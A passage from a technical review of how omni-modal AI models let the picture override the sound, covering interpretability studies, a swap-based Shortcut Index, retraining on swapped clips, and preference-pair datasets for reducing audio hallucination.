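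The 30 percent needs careful interpretation, however, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 16 tries 99 percent of the time. Real models tend to repeat their answers more than a random guesser would, but the rule must still remove many questions that the picture does not answer. The questions that survive are mostly those where the picture points firmly to a wrong option. Consistent with this, Qwen3-VL scored 1.8 percent on the cleaned Daily-Omni, far below chance. OmniClean is therefore better understood as a test of conflict than as a sample of questions that need sound. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni fell to 31.8 percent, and the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering fell from 70.7 to 42.6 percent. Both must be getting some information from the sound, since the picture alone almost always leads to the wrong answer.

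Tests made of such questions also hide the habit of answering from the picture that ordinary clips teach, because the habit raises the score.

### Where the sound gets lost

A weak audio encoder and a language model that doesn't use the output of a good one can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different training. Selvakumar and colleagues separated the two with the logit lens, a standard tool that applies the model's final step, which scores every possible next token, to vectors from earlier layers. This shows which word each vector is closest to.

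Qwen2.5-Omni's vectors at the positions that hold the sound turned into words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. Names of sound sources were common, actions were less common, and descriptions such as "light music" were rare. A judge compared these words with the reference captions and scored them at 61.4 percent, versus 23 percent for the model's written descriptions of swapped clips. The gap was larger for MiniCPM-o 2.6 (75.4 versus 22.1 percent) and smaller for VideoLLaMA 2.1 (59.9 versus 34.1 percent).

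The two scores are not quite comparable. The first counts how many of the real sounds appear among the decoded words, while the second also penalizes invented sounds, which exaggerates the gap. But the judge found real sounds among the decoded words even for clips where the written description left them out completely, so an encoder that fails to pick up sounds cannot explain those failures.

To find out what stops the information from reaching the answer, Selvakumar and colleagues blocked parts of the model's attention. The attention weights in a layer are

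$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)$$

where the fraction scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask *M* is normally 0 for every earlier position. Setting it to minus infinity for the picture positions gives them a weight of zero, so the words being written cannot draw on the picture in that layer. The researchers did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time, then repeated it with the sound positions.

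On swapped clips, blocking the picture in the last layers improved the score for describing the sound by about half, while blocking the sound in those layers lowered it by up to half. Blocking the sound did not worsen descriptions of the picture. On ordinary clips, blocking the sound lowered the score by only about 10 percent, even when the question was about the sound, because the picture could supply most of the answer. VideoLLaMA 2.1 improved in the same way on swapped clips, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less.

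The best evidence that the picture overrides the sound comes from an experiment in which researchers changed one thing inside the model and the answer changed. The model's attention pattern is consistent with this result. Generated tokens place 40 to 50 percent of their attention on the sound in the first few layers and almost none later, while attention to the picture rises to 20 to 40 percent in layers 15 to 30.

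Yan and colleagues used another method and found that the choice between sources happens at a similar depth. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on each layer's vectors to predict which of the three sources a model would choose. In the first 30 percent of layers, the probes did little better than chance. Their accuracy rose steeply between 40 and 70 percent of the way through the model and reached about 90 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni.

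They then used the best probe, with no further training, to predict errors on AVHBench. For questions about absent sounds, they checked whether the probe's estimate that the picture or the text would determine the answer was higher when the model hallucinated. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the hallucinated one had the higher estimate 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is good enough to flag suspicious answers, but not to trust the answers it doesn't flag.

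Yan and colleagues write that the preference causes the hallucinations, but a probe can only show that the two are correlated. When Cho and Park compared three models' answers to the same content as sound and as an image, they found a part of the internal vectors that predicted whether the two answers would differ. Pushing the vectors along that part changed the answers no more than pushing them in a random direction, while pushing along the part that encoded the answer changed them a great deal. Their models never received a conflict clip, so the result does not contradict Yan and colleagues, but it does mean that a signal that predicts errors well may be useless as a training target.

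Nguyen and colleagues also used probes, to test whether models register that a question contains a false detail. The main difficulty is that the wording can give it away, since a false detail may simply be an unusual one. A classifier that saw only the text got 73 percent for false visual details and 71 percent for false audio details. The researchers therefore removed from the models' vectors whatever the text could predict, and trained the probes again. For seven of the eight models, accuracy was then 77 to 81 percent for visual details and 65 to 70 percent for audio details. (They set aside the eighth, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose best probe scored close to 100 percent as early as the second layer.)

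The visual result is convincing, but the audio result is not. Two-thirds of the probe's examples contained no false detail, so a probe that always predicted no false detail would be 67 percent accurate. The audio result need not conflict with the logit-lens result. Selvakumar and colleagues looked for the names of sounds at the positions where the sound enters, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked at the last position before the answer for a sign that the sound contradicts the question. A model could recognise a string melody without comparing it with the drumbeat mentioned in the question.

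Nguyen and colleagues also used a probe to adjust the models' answers, raising the scores of the two "incorrect detail" options when the probe flagged a likely incorrect detail. The average of accuracy on ordinary and false-detail questions rose by 15 points across the eight models, or by 10 points when the researchers limited the loss on ordinary questions to 3 points. Without that limit, seven of the models became worse at ordinary questions. The probe could also use the wording of the question, so the gain does not prove that the models detected more than their answers reflected. It mainly shows that their threshold for choosing an "incorrect detail" option was too high.

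### False sounds that do not come from the picture

Models sometimes invent sounds for reasons unrelated to the picture. One group of CMM samples has only sound, and the questions are about absent sounds that often accompany the real ones, such as barking when a dog only whimpers. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly denied just 14.5 percent of these, and Qwen2-Audio, an audio-only model, denied 34.5 percent. GroundingGPT answered "yes" every time. Because these samples have no picture, the errors must come from confusing similar sounds, from associations in the training captions, or from a general tendency to say "yes".

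A larger language model may help a system reject descriptions that sound ordinary but are false. Leng and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a model for pictures and text, on videos that defy common sense, such as fish flying through the air. The version with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model rejected 55 percent of these false descriptions, and the 72-billion version rejected 75.5 percent. Size made almost no difference to errors caused by things often appearing together in training captions.

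Habits can also come from the model that developers start with. Developers build many omni-modal models by adding an audio encoder to a model for pictures and text, as they did when they built InternOmni from InternVL. Selvakumar and colleagues compared these two models in the same way they had compared Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2.5-VL, and found that 90 percent of InternOmni's words about sounds were among InternVL's three most likely choices. Some of this overlap again comes from ordinary fluency, but its size suggests that the sound changed little of what InternOmni wrote.

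### Which part of the model to train

If the encoder or the projector were the main problem, training on sounds paired with text would solve most of it. Kim and colleagues tested this on Video-LLaMA, whose original training included no audio data. In one version, they trained only the layers that connect the audio encoder to the language model, using captioned sounds. In another, they used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, to train the language model on 87,624 questions about 10,327 videos. A third version combined both. The encoders stayed fixed in all three. The table gives accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound.

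| Part trained | Sound and picture (%) | Sound alone (%) | Cost of adding the picture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 55.7 | 5.5 |
| Audio connection | 58.1 | 63.5 | 5.4 |
| Language model | 76.6 | 80.6 | 4.0 |
| Both | 77.3 | 81.1 | 3.8 |

Training the language model gave by far the larger gain, and training the audio connection as well added less than a point. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the language model's training questions came from the same pipeline as the test, while the connection layers were trained on captions. Some of the gain must come from learning to answer "no", since the original model answered "yes" to every question.

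The last column is more relevant to conflicts between sound and picture. Before training, adding the picture lowered Video-LLaMA's score by 5.5 points, and after both parts were trained, it still lowered the score by 3.8. Training mostly improved the model's answers to questions about sound, with or without a picture. The model improved much less at ignoring the picture, even though its training questions included silent objects.

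For newer models such as Qwen2.5-Omni, the case for training the language model is even stronger. The logit lens reveals many of the right sounds inside the model, but the picture interferes with them in the later layers. Training only the projector leaves those layers unchanged. It could make the sound vectors more prominent, but it cannot teach the model to weigh the same sound differently for "What do you hear?" and "What do you see?", because the projector processes the sound without access to the question.

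The projector and encoder still matter when the model has not recognised the sound. Asking the question again without the picture is a simple test for this. If a model identifies a trumpet from the sound alone but reports a cello when one is on screen, the language model needs training on clips where sound and picture disagree. If it misses the trumpet even without a picture, more such clips will not help much until the audio side improves or the model loses a habit of guessing from the words of the question. Many models will have both faults, and then it makes sense to train both parts.

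Improving each sense separately does not seem enough. When the StepFun-Audio Team trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on a balanced mixture of picture-and-text and sound-and-text examples, the gains on their cleaned benchmarks were small and uneven. The first broad improvement came when training included examples with picture and sound together.

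## Swapping sound and picture between clips to test and retrain a model

Ma and Lin measure how much sound and picture each influence a model's answers by swapping both between two recordings. A wrong answer alone, such as reporting a cello when a trumpet plays, does not show how much the picture influenced the model. Ma and Lin then retrain the model on the same kind of swapped clips. On questions they held back for a final test, retraining cut the picture's share of the influence by 60 percent, but the model's written answers still followed the sound in only a little over half of the clips where sound and picture conflicted.

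### Four combinations from two recordings

The test uses one question and two recordings for which the answers differ. If the question is "Is there a cello sound?", one recording might show a cello and have its sound, making the answer "yes", while the other has the picture and sound of a trumpet, making the answer "no". Combining each picture with each sound gives four clips, two original and two swapped.

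For each of the four, Ma and Lin compute an answer margin:

$$m_{uv} = \log p(\text{yes} \mid q, i_u, a_v) - \log p(\text{no} \mid q, i_u, a_v)$$

Here *q* is the question, *i<sub>u</sub>* the picture from recording *u*, and *a<sub>v</sub>* the sound from recording *v*. Recording *o* ("own") is the one whose answer is "yes", and *x* is its partner. A positive margin means the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and a margin of 1 means the probability of "yes" is about 2.7 times that of "no". The model must answer without writing any reasoning first.

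Suppose a model has these margins:

| Picture | Sound | Correct answer | Margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | Yes | 3.0 | Yes |
| Cello | Trumpet | No | 0.5 | Yes |
| Trumpet | Cello | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | No | −2.0 | No |

The audio effect is the average drop in the margin when the trumpet sound replaces the cello sound:

$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{oo} - m_{ox}) + (m_{xo} - m_{xx})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3.0 - 0.5) + (0.7 + 2.0)\big] = 2.6$$

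The picture effect is the average drop when the trumpet picture replaces the cello picture:

$$E_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{oo} - m_{xo}) + (m_{ox} - m_{xx})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3.0 - 0.7) + (0.5 + 2.0)\big] = 2.4$$

The Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the two effects:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|} = \frac{2.4}{2.6 + 2.4} = 0.48$$

The index is 0 for a model that answers questions about sound from the sound alone, and 0.5 when sound and picture matter equally. For questions about the picture, the ideal is 1. The model in the example answers correctly on both original clips, so it would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, even though the picture influences its answers almost as much as the sound.

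In this example, swapping the sound lowers the margin by 2.5 under the cello picture and by 2.7 under the trumpet picture. Half the difference between those two figures is the interaction:

$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{oo} - m_{ox} - m_{xo} + m_{xx}) = -0.1$$

A large interaction would mean that the influence of one stream depends heavily on the other. Swapping the sound under only one picture could then give a misleading figure, so Ma and Lin use all four combinations.

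Removing a stream is simpler than swapping it, but only swapping makes the sound and picture disagree. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, asked Qwen2.5-Omni to choose the class that best described a clip's sound. Silencing the clips raised its accuracy from 46.6 to 54.4 percent, because the picture is a good clue to the missing sound, as when a dog is visible. (Their text gives 46.6 percent for the silent clips, but their tables give that figure for clips with sound.) *When Audio and Video Mislead* (2026), an audit of models that recognise emotions in conversation, compares the two methods by replacing a speaker's audio and video with material from other dialogues and, separately, leaving them out.

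### The picture's share before retraining

Ma and Lin took their test questions from MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset of questions about musical performances. They kept the 387 yes-or-no questions that had at least two recordings for each answer, and drew two pairs of recordings for each question. They used 130 questions for development and held back the other 257 until they had finished training. The model received one still picture and the sound.

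On the 65 development questions about sound, Qwen2.5-Omni had an index of 0.48. HumanOmniV2, which is Qwen2.5-Omni with further supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to improve its reasoning, had 0.50, so the further training neither caused the problem nor fixed it. MiniCPM-o 2.6, from another developer, had 0.55. The wording of the prompt changed the index somewhat, as Qwen2.5-Omni had 0.42 without the usual system prompt and output format.

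Several checks support the index:

- When Ma and Lin shuffled the links between questions and recordings 1,000 times, both effects averaged about zero. The real effects were far outside the range that shuffling produced.
- For questions about the picture, the same models had indices of 0.72 to 0.80, so the formula does not return one half for every question.
- The two effects together varied more than sixfold across models and prompts, while the index stayed between 0.42 and 0.57. It therefore does not simply reflect how large a model's margins are.
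- HumanOmniV2 preferred the answer that fitted the sound in exactly half of the conflict clips, as an index of 0.50 would suggest.

The interaction was negative for every model, probably because the margin stops growing once both streams support "yes". It was always smaller than either main effect.

The index was near one half on the music questions but lower on 104 AVQA questions about everyday sounds, at 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.30 for HumanOmniV2. Sound had a larger effect on the everyday questions than on the music questions, and the picture had a smaller one. Instruments may be harder for the models to tell apart by sound than dogs and cars.

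### Labelling each combination by the stream in question

The four combinations include the conflicts between sound and picture that ordinary training data lacks, so they only need labels. DMC-Repair (for "designated-modality counterfactuals") labels each clip with the answer for the recording that supplied its designated stream.

| Picture | Sound | From one recording? | "Is there a cello sound?" | "Is there a cello in the entire video?" |
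|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cello | Trumpet | No | No | Yes |
| Trumpet | Cello | No | Yes | No |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | Yes | No | No |

For the question about the sound, the cello picture goes with "yes" once and with "no" once, and so does the trumpet picture. The clips from one recording also have one "yes" and one "no", as do the swapped clips. For a clip chosen at random from the four,

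$$\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{picture}] = \Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{whether the streams match}] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With only the two original clips, the picture predicts the answer as well as the sound does. Once the swapped clips are added, the sound still predicts it every time, but neither the picture alone nor whether the clip matches does better than chance. A model could still work out the answer by combining those two clues, since a cello picture in a matching clip means a cello sound, but it needs the sound to tell whether the clip matches.

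Training on both questions about the sound and questions about the picture also makes the model use the question's wording to decide which to rely on, because a model that always relied on one would answer questions about the other incorrectly.

The training loss compares the right answer *y*\* for a clip *c* with the other recording's answer *ȳ*:

$$L(c) = \max\big(0,\; \tau - [s(y^{*} \mid c) - s(\bar{y} \mid c)]\big)$$

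The score *s* is an answer's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, so that long instrument names are not at a disadvantage. The hinge loss falls as the right answer's score rises relative to the wrong answer's, and stays at zero once the lead reaches the threshold τ, which Ma and Lin set to 1.

In the earlier example, the right answer leads by 3.0 and 2.0 on the two original clips, so their loss is zero. On the cello picture with the trumpet sound, the right answer trails by 0.5, for a loss of 1.5. On the trumpet picture with the cello sound, it leads by 0.7, for a loss of 0.3. Only the swapped clips therefore contribute to the training update. This loss reaches zero only when the right answer leads by at least 1, whereas DPO's loss can fall while the wrong answer remains more probable.

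Ma and Lin built 6,176 training clips from 2,036 pairs of MUSIC-AVQA recordings, after removing every question and recording that appears in the test sets. Of these pairs, 461 had questions about the sound, 591 about the picture and 984 about both. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that they had fine-tuned on HumanOmniV2's first-stage data. Retraining all parameters of its language model took about three hours on four GPUs.

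### Results on the sealed questions

Ma and Lin registered seven hypotheses before they opened the sealed set, and the results met all seven criteria. On the set's 128 questions about sound, the Shortcut Index fell from 0.559 to 0.224, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.39 for the drop. The audio-following rate on conflict clips also rose by 13.7 points, from about 43 to 56 percent, in written answers where the model described the clip and reasoned first. On questions about the picture, the index rose by 0.18 towards its ideal of 1, so the model had not just learned to favour sound.

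The index counts shifts in both directions, so 0.224 remains even though the picture has almost no systematic effect after retraining. On the development questions, the average picture effect fell from 1.05 to 0.07. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, fell less, from 1.28 to 0.34. The picture therefore still shifts individual answers, but about as often away from what it shows as towards it.

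The modest audio-following rate shows why the index isn't enough by itself. Suppose a model has a margin of 1.5 whenever the cello plays and 0.5 whenever the trumpet plays, regardless of the picture. Its index is 0, but it always answers "yes", so it follows the sound in only half of the conflict clips. A similar problem probably limits the retrained model, which got only 72 percent of the development questions about sound right when it had to answer immediately, even on the original clips, where nothing conflicts.

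That 72 percent was still higher than the 64 percent before retraining. Accuracy on original clips moved from 83 to 81 percent for questions about the picture and from 51 to 54 percent for questions about both streams, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. So for questions about the sound, the model gained more from using the sound than it lost by ignoring any useful evidence in the picture.

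### Leaving out parts of the method

To find out which parts of the method matter, Ma and Lin trained versions that each lacked one part. All of these versions used LoRA, and the table compares them with a LoRA version of the full method. The last three columns give percentages of written answers on the sealed conflict clips.

| Training clips | Shortcut Index | Followed sound | Followed picture | Unusable |
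|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.56 | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 |
| All four combinations | 0.21 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 |
| One swap direction | 0.28 | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 |
| Mismatch labels | 0.42 | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 |
| One stream dropped | 0.40 | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 |

Dropping a stream keeps the correct labels but removes the conflict, since a missing picture does not contradict anything. The index fell by less than half as much as with the full method. Fewer written answers followed the picture, but nearly all of that drop was matched by a rise in unusable answers, and the share that followed the audio rose by only one point.

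Trained with mismatch labels, the model learned to report that picture and sound disagree. It did so in about a third of its written answers, and the scoring counted nearly all of these as unusable because the question required "yes" or "no". That scoring is harsh, but even among usable answers, this version followed the sound only 53 percent of the time, versus 67 percent for the full method.

Using one swap direction means adding only one of the two swapped clips to each pair of originals. Within each pair, the mismatch then occurs with only one answer, so the model can use it as a clue without identifying the instrument. This version achieved 80 percent of the reduction in the index but gained only about two points in audio-following. Formatting problems caused part of the shortfall. Many unusable answers had a malformed answer tag, and when Ma and Lin excluded all unusable answers, the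 gap to the full method shrank from 16 to 12 points.

In a separate comparison on the development questions, training on the original clips alone reduced the index by 0.10, while training on all four combinations from the same pool reduced it by 0.30. Training on the originals alone did not detectably improve audio-following.

The choice of loss mattered much less than the choice of clips. Ordinary cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the right answer, achieved 89 percent of the reduction that the hinge loss did. LoRA matched full retraining while training 148 times fewer parameters. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to complete the sets of four before tuning the loss.

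### New data and later training

The same clips also worked for MiniCPM-o 2.6. Its index fell by about half on the sealed questions, the picture effect dropped to about a tenth of its former size, and the audio effect shrank by a fifth.

Ma and Lin then tested the retrained Qwen model on AVQA, which it had not been trained on. The model had apparently learned more than facts about instruments, because the index fell from 0.39 to 0.22 and accuracy on original clips rose from 68 to 82 percent. On the 40 AVQA questions for which they collected written answers, audio-following also rose, from 44 to 63 percent.

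After retraining, the model's accuracy on AVHBench questions about whether a visible object is making sound rose by 5.8 points, to 67.7 percent. The gain came from audible objects. The model recognised 62 percent of them, up from 49 percent. Its accuracy on silent objects fell slightly, so it was no less likely to invent sounds. A single accuracy figure for "audio hallucination" combines both kinds of object, so it can rise even when the model doesn't invent fewer sounds.

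The gains survived further training. Ma and Lin trained the retrained model for another 8,274 steps, using GRPO on HumanOmniV2's data. On the sealed questions, the index did not change and audio-following rose by another 9 points. Using GRPO with added rewards for using the right stream, instead of the repair, did not remove the picture's influence.

Although the index did not change during GRPO, the picture effect grew. Its average size on the development questions rose from 0.34 to 0.51, still well below the original 1.28. On AVQA, where both effects are available, the picture effect rose from 0.32 to 0.47 and the audio effect from 1.52 to 2.04, so their ratio barely changed. Tracking both effects as well as the index would help a developer see whether the picture is regaining influence.

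### Training on swapped clips with many possible answers

Chen and colleagues had already retrained a model on swapped clips in 2025, with sound classes as the possible answers instead of "yes" and "no". They took clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips labelled by sound, and kept those in which one clearly visible object makes the only prominent sound. Their test set, MMA-Bench, has 658 of these clips and a swapped copy of each. For every clip, a model has to pick the class that best describes the picture and the one that best describes the sound.

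On questions about sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 percent on the original clips and 25 percent on the swapped ones. Qwen3-Omni fell from 57 to 15 percent and Qwen2.5-Omni from 47 to 25 percent.

For training, Chen and colleagues took 1,207 clips from a separate part of AudioSet and paired each with ten clips from other classes, which gave 13,277 clips including the originals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni with LoRA to answer both questions about each clip. Its accuracy on sound rose to 80 percent for swapped clips and 88 percent for originals. Its accuracy on the picture rose from 59 to 94 percent for swapped clips.

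These gains are much larger than Ma and Lin's, but the two tests are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of clip, with the same questions and many of the same classes, and they had used Qwen2.5-Omni itself to help select the clips. When they trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half, accuracy on the sound of swapped clips rose from 25 to 55 percent. That result is probably a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar sounds.

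The picture is also still a useful clue in their training set. They repeated the original clips until these made up half of the examples, so the picture matches the correct sound class half of the time, far more often than a random guess among 58 classes would. In Ma and Lin's sets of four, the picture also matches the correct answer half of the time, but this is no better than chance because there are only two possible answers. The strong results suggest that a model can learn to use the sound even when the picture is still a partly reliable clue.

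The retrained model's accuracy on AVHBench questions about visible but possibly silent objects rose from 72 to 80 percent. Its accuracy on questions about whether picture and sound match stayed at 49.6 percent, which is chance level, so learning to name each stream had not taught the model to compare them.

Two other results point to weaknesses that retraining on swapped clips doesn't fix. When Chen and colleagues put a false caption before the question, the retrained model, which had learned to resist misleading pictures, named the sound correctly in only 29 percent of ordinary clips, compared with 88 percent without the caption. Making it reason step by step also cut its accuracy on the sound of swapped clips from 80 to 55 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that it describes the picture first and is then influenced by its own description. If so, a test that only collects immediate answers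 will overstate how accurately a model identifies sounds when it reasons step by step.

### Training on shifted, muted and replaced sound

Before training a model to report mismatches, Wen and colleagues tested six recent models on their edited videos of accidents. With the sound muted, five of the six described sounds in more than 80 percent of cases. Qwen3-Omni never reported the silence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported it in 13 percent of cases. With the sound shifted by about two seconds, Qwen3-Omni called the picture and sound synchronised in 98 percent of cases.

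The scores for replaced soundtracks are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues asked the models to describe what they saw and heard, and counted an answer as correct only if it indicated that the two did not match. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct in 18 percent of cases and Qwen3-Omni in 37 percent. A model that described an unrelated soundtrack faithfully but did not mention the mismatch could therefore fail.

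They first train Qwen3-Omni on the edited videos with supervised fine-tuning, then use DPO on about 10,000 preference pairs from both edited and ordinary videos. One kind of pair uses the same balancing idea as Ma and Lin's sets of four. It contains the answer "synchronised", which is preferred for the original video, and an answer describing a shift, which is preferred for the shifted video. Neither answer is better overall, so the model has to compare the timing of picture and sound.

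Accuracy on synchronisation rose from 34.3 to 83.1 percent. A model that called every clip synchronised would get about the starting figure, since two-thirds of the test clips have shifted sound. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 73.9 percent, so most of the gain came before the preference training. On VGGSoundSync, a set of clips from a different source, accuracy rose from 36.8 to 56.4 percent.

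Learning about timing did little to help the model with muted or replaced sound. It improved much more on these after Wen and colleagues added some examples of both to the fine-tuning, and the average gain across shifted, muted and replaced sound was then 28 points. They have not yet run a full training study for muted or replaced sound, but the result so far suggests that a model needs examples of each kind of conflict it should handle.

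### Silence, timing and open answers

Training on swapped clips doesn't cover silence, because every swapped clip contains some sound. Chen and colleagues tested their retrained model on silent clips with "None of the above" added to the list of classes. The model never chose that option for the sound, but when the frames were black, it chose that option for the picture 90 percent of the time. Muted clips would be an obvious addition to the training set, since the right answer to "What do you hear?" is easy to supply.

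Ma and Lin's test can't measure timing, because a still picture has no moment at which a sound should occur. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026) shows that current models have trouble with timing too. Each test video contained four actions and an added cue sound, and a model had to identify which action was happening when the cue sounded. Shifting the cue by 4 to 16 seconds moved it to a different action. The model then chose the new correct action in only 23 to 29 percent of cases, about the rate expected from guessing, and the old one in 34 to 38 percent.

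All of Ma and Lin's training clips were musical performances. AVQA and AVHBench provide some evidence beyond music, but every question in the tests of the index and of audio-following had a yes-or-no answer. The training questions had 42 possible answers, including instruments and numbers.

Retraining also did little to improve the model's descriptions of sound, because the loss applies only to the final answer. On AVHBench, more than 80% of the retrained model's responses still left the sound description empty. For one clip in the music set whose sound and picture disagreed, the model described the violin melody on the soundtrack but still based its answer on the picture.

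The method also needs recordings that share a question but have different short answers. Of 2,521 candidate yes-or-no questions in MUSIC-AVQA, only 387 had the required two recordings per answer. Any two recordings can share the question "What do you hear?", but the label for a swapped clip then has to be a full description of the sound. The wrong answer also has to be a description, and it is most useful if it includes the false sounds that the picture would lead a model to report.

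## Building preference pairs that contain a real conflict

Preference training on open-ended answers needs both true and false descriptions, and language models can write both. Three research groups have built training sets this way, for OmniDPO in 2025 and for MoD-DPO and ACPO (audio-contrastive preference optimization, the method in *Don't Let the Video Speak*) in 2026. OmniDPO always keeps a recording's own sound with its picture, while the other two also use clips that combine sound and picture from different recordings.

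The preference sets use two kinds of pairs. An answer pair has one clip and two answers, one better than the other. An input pair has one answer and two versions of the clip, and the model should give the answer a higher probability when given the version that supports it.

Two made-up recordings serve as the example for all three methods. In one, a police car drives past a row of shops with its siren wailing. In the other, a dog barks in a garden while a woman laughs.

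### OmniDPO: describing a clip with and without its sound

Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that made MMA-Bench, built OmniDPO from MSR-VTT, a large set of captioned videos. They discarded clips without an audio track, then used Qwen2-Audio, a model for sound and text, to write a short summary of each remaining clip's audio, such as "a siren over traffic".

Qwen2.5-VL, which has no audio input, describes each clip once with the summary and once without it. The description written with the summary becomes the better answer, and the other becomes the worse one. For instance, the better answer might be "A police car drives past shops with its siren wailing" and the worse one "A police car drives past shops". In an example from the paper, the better answer says that a band is singing for a music video, while the worse one says that the band is posing silently for a photo shoot.

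To make input pairs, the pipeline adds random noise to either the sound or the picture and leaves the better answer unchanged. The model should assign a lower probability to "with its siren wailing" when the audio is noisy. The full set has 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos.

The answer pairs have the weakness that Baid and colleagues pointed out in ordinary clips, because the picture of the police car is enough to suggest the better answer. Training on answer pairs alone raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on AVHBench questions about sound only from 67.6 to 68.7 percent. Training on input pairs with noisy sound, in which the sound changes and the picture stays the same, raised it to 76.7 percent. The full method reached 77.5 percent, so these input pairs alone produced nearly all of the gain.

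Used alone, input pairs with a noisy picture slightly lowered accuracy on the sound questions, to 66.3 percent. In the CMM group that has sound but no picture, the model correctly denied hearing 63 percent of absent sounds, down from 78 percent. Pairs that stress only one stream can make the model worse at using the other.

### MoD-DPO: describing each stream separately

In OmniDPO, the model that writes the preferred answer can see the picture, so it may add sounds that the picture suggests. Chaubey and colleagues avoid this in MoD-DPO by describing the picture and the sound separately. They take clips from three captioned collections, MSR-VTT, VALOR and AudioCaps. GPT-4o describes the picture from one frame per second, and the image-tagging model RAM++ lists the visible objects. Audio Flamingo 3, a model for sound and text, describes the soundtrack. In most cases the researchers also make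 a swapped clip by combining the picture from one clip with the sound from another, such as a police car with the sound of a garden.

GPT-4o next compares the sound description with the list of visible objects and sorts the clip's contents into categories like AVHBench's. In the swapped clip, the police car is visible but silent, while the dog and the woman are audible but out of view. Templates like AVHBench's turn the sorted items into yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o checks the answers against the descriptions.

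In the last step, GPT-4o writes a better answer from the stream the question is about and a worse one from the other stream. It also writes pairs of full descriptions. The swapped clip could produce these four pairs:

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the police car making sound in the audio?" | "No. A dog barks and a woman laughs." | "Yes. The police car passes with its siren on." |
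| "Is the dog visible in the video?" | "No. The video shows a police car passing shops." | "Yes. A dog is barking outside the shops." |
| "Describe only the audio in detail." | "A dog barks while a woman laughs." | "A siren wails as a car drives past." |
| "Describe only the video in detail." | "A police car drives past a row of shops." | "A dog stands next to a laughing woman." |

The real set has 18,112 pairs from 10,854 videos. In one pair, the audio track contains panting and the question is whether a chair is making sound. The better answer says no and mentions the panting. The worse one says yes and adds that a dog can be seen "barking on the noisy chair", which is so odd that a model may not need the sound to reject it. A pair about a sewing machine is harder because the worse answer correctly says that a machine is audible but wrongly concludes that it is out of view.

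Every object in the templates' questions about sound is visible, whether the answer is "yes" or "no", so the model can't guess the answer from whether an object is visible. In ordinary clips, it can still guess from the type of object, because chairs are usually silent and barking dogs are not. Swapped clips make this guess less reliable by including dogs that make no sound.

However, a model could learn a new shortcut from swapped clips, which is to answer "no" whenever picture and sound do not fit together. When the sound comes from another recording, most visible objects are silent and most audible ones are out of view, so the right answer to nearly every yes-or-no question is "no". Original clips provide the missing "yes" answers.

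This may explain why mixing original and swapped clips worked best for Chaubey and colleagues. Before their training, Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 72.07 percent accuracy on AVHBench. Training on original clips alone raised this to 76.69 percent, swapped clips alone to 78.24, and both together to 80.42.

These averages include the questions about whether sound and picture match. Swapped clips probably help especially with those, so the differences do not show how much each choice reduces invented sounds. AVHBench is also a fairly easy test of what the model learned, because its questions are so similar to the training questions. The scores can't be compared with OmniDPO's either, because the same untrained model scored 67.6 percent on questions about sound in the OmniDPO study and 77.4 percent in the MoD-DPO study.

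### Which wrong answers and corrupted copies work best

Chaubey and colleagues also tested worse answers that had nothing to do with the clip. For the police car with the garden sound, such an answer might be "A piano plays in a concert hall." Average accuracy on AVHBench was 77.91 percent with irrelevant answers and 80.42 percent with answers drawn from the wrong stream. DPO lowers the probability of either kind, but a model shown a police car was already unlikely to report a piano, so training against that answer corrects few real mistakes. Irrelevant answers still gave about 70 percent of the improvement over the untrained model that wrong-stream answers gave.

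MoD-DPO's loss also needs a corrupted copy of each stream to train sensitivity and invariance. The paper compares several ways of making these copies: filling the stream with zeros, replacing it with random noise, swapping in the stream from a random clip, and diffusion, which mixes in a little noise at each of many steps.

| Corrupted copy | AVHBench average accuracy (%) | Absent things correctly denied on CMM (%) |
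|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.07 | 84.6 |
| Diffusion, 10 steps | 72.72 | 84.9 |
| Diffusion, 50 steps | 76.92 | 85.4 |
| Zeros | 77.03 | 86.1 |
| Stream from a random clip | 79.03 | 86.3 |
| Random noise | 79.93 | 87.3 |
| Diffusion, 500 steps | 80.42 | 87.2 |

Each AVHBench average covers about 5,300 questions, so its margin of error is roughly one point, before counting differences between training runs. That leaves the order of the top three uncertain, but slight diffusion clearly does poorly. Chaubey and colleagues attribute this to the slightly corrupted copy being too similar to the original. If the siren is still easy to hear, training pushes the model to change an answer that is still right.

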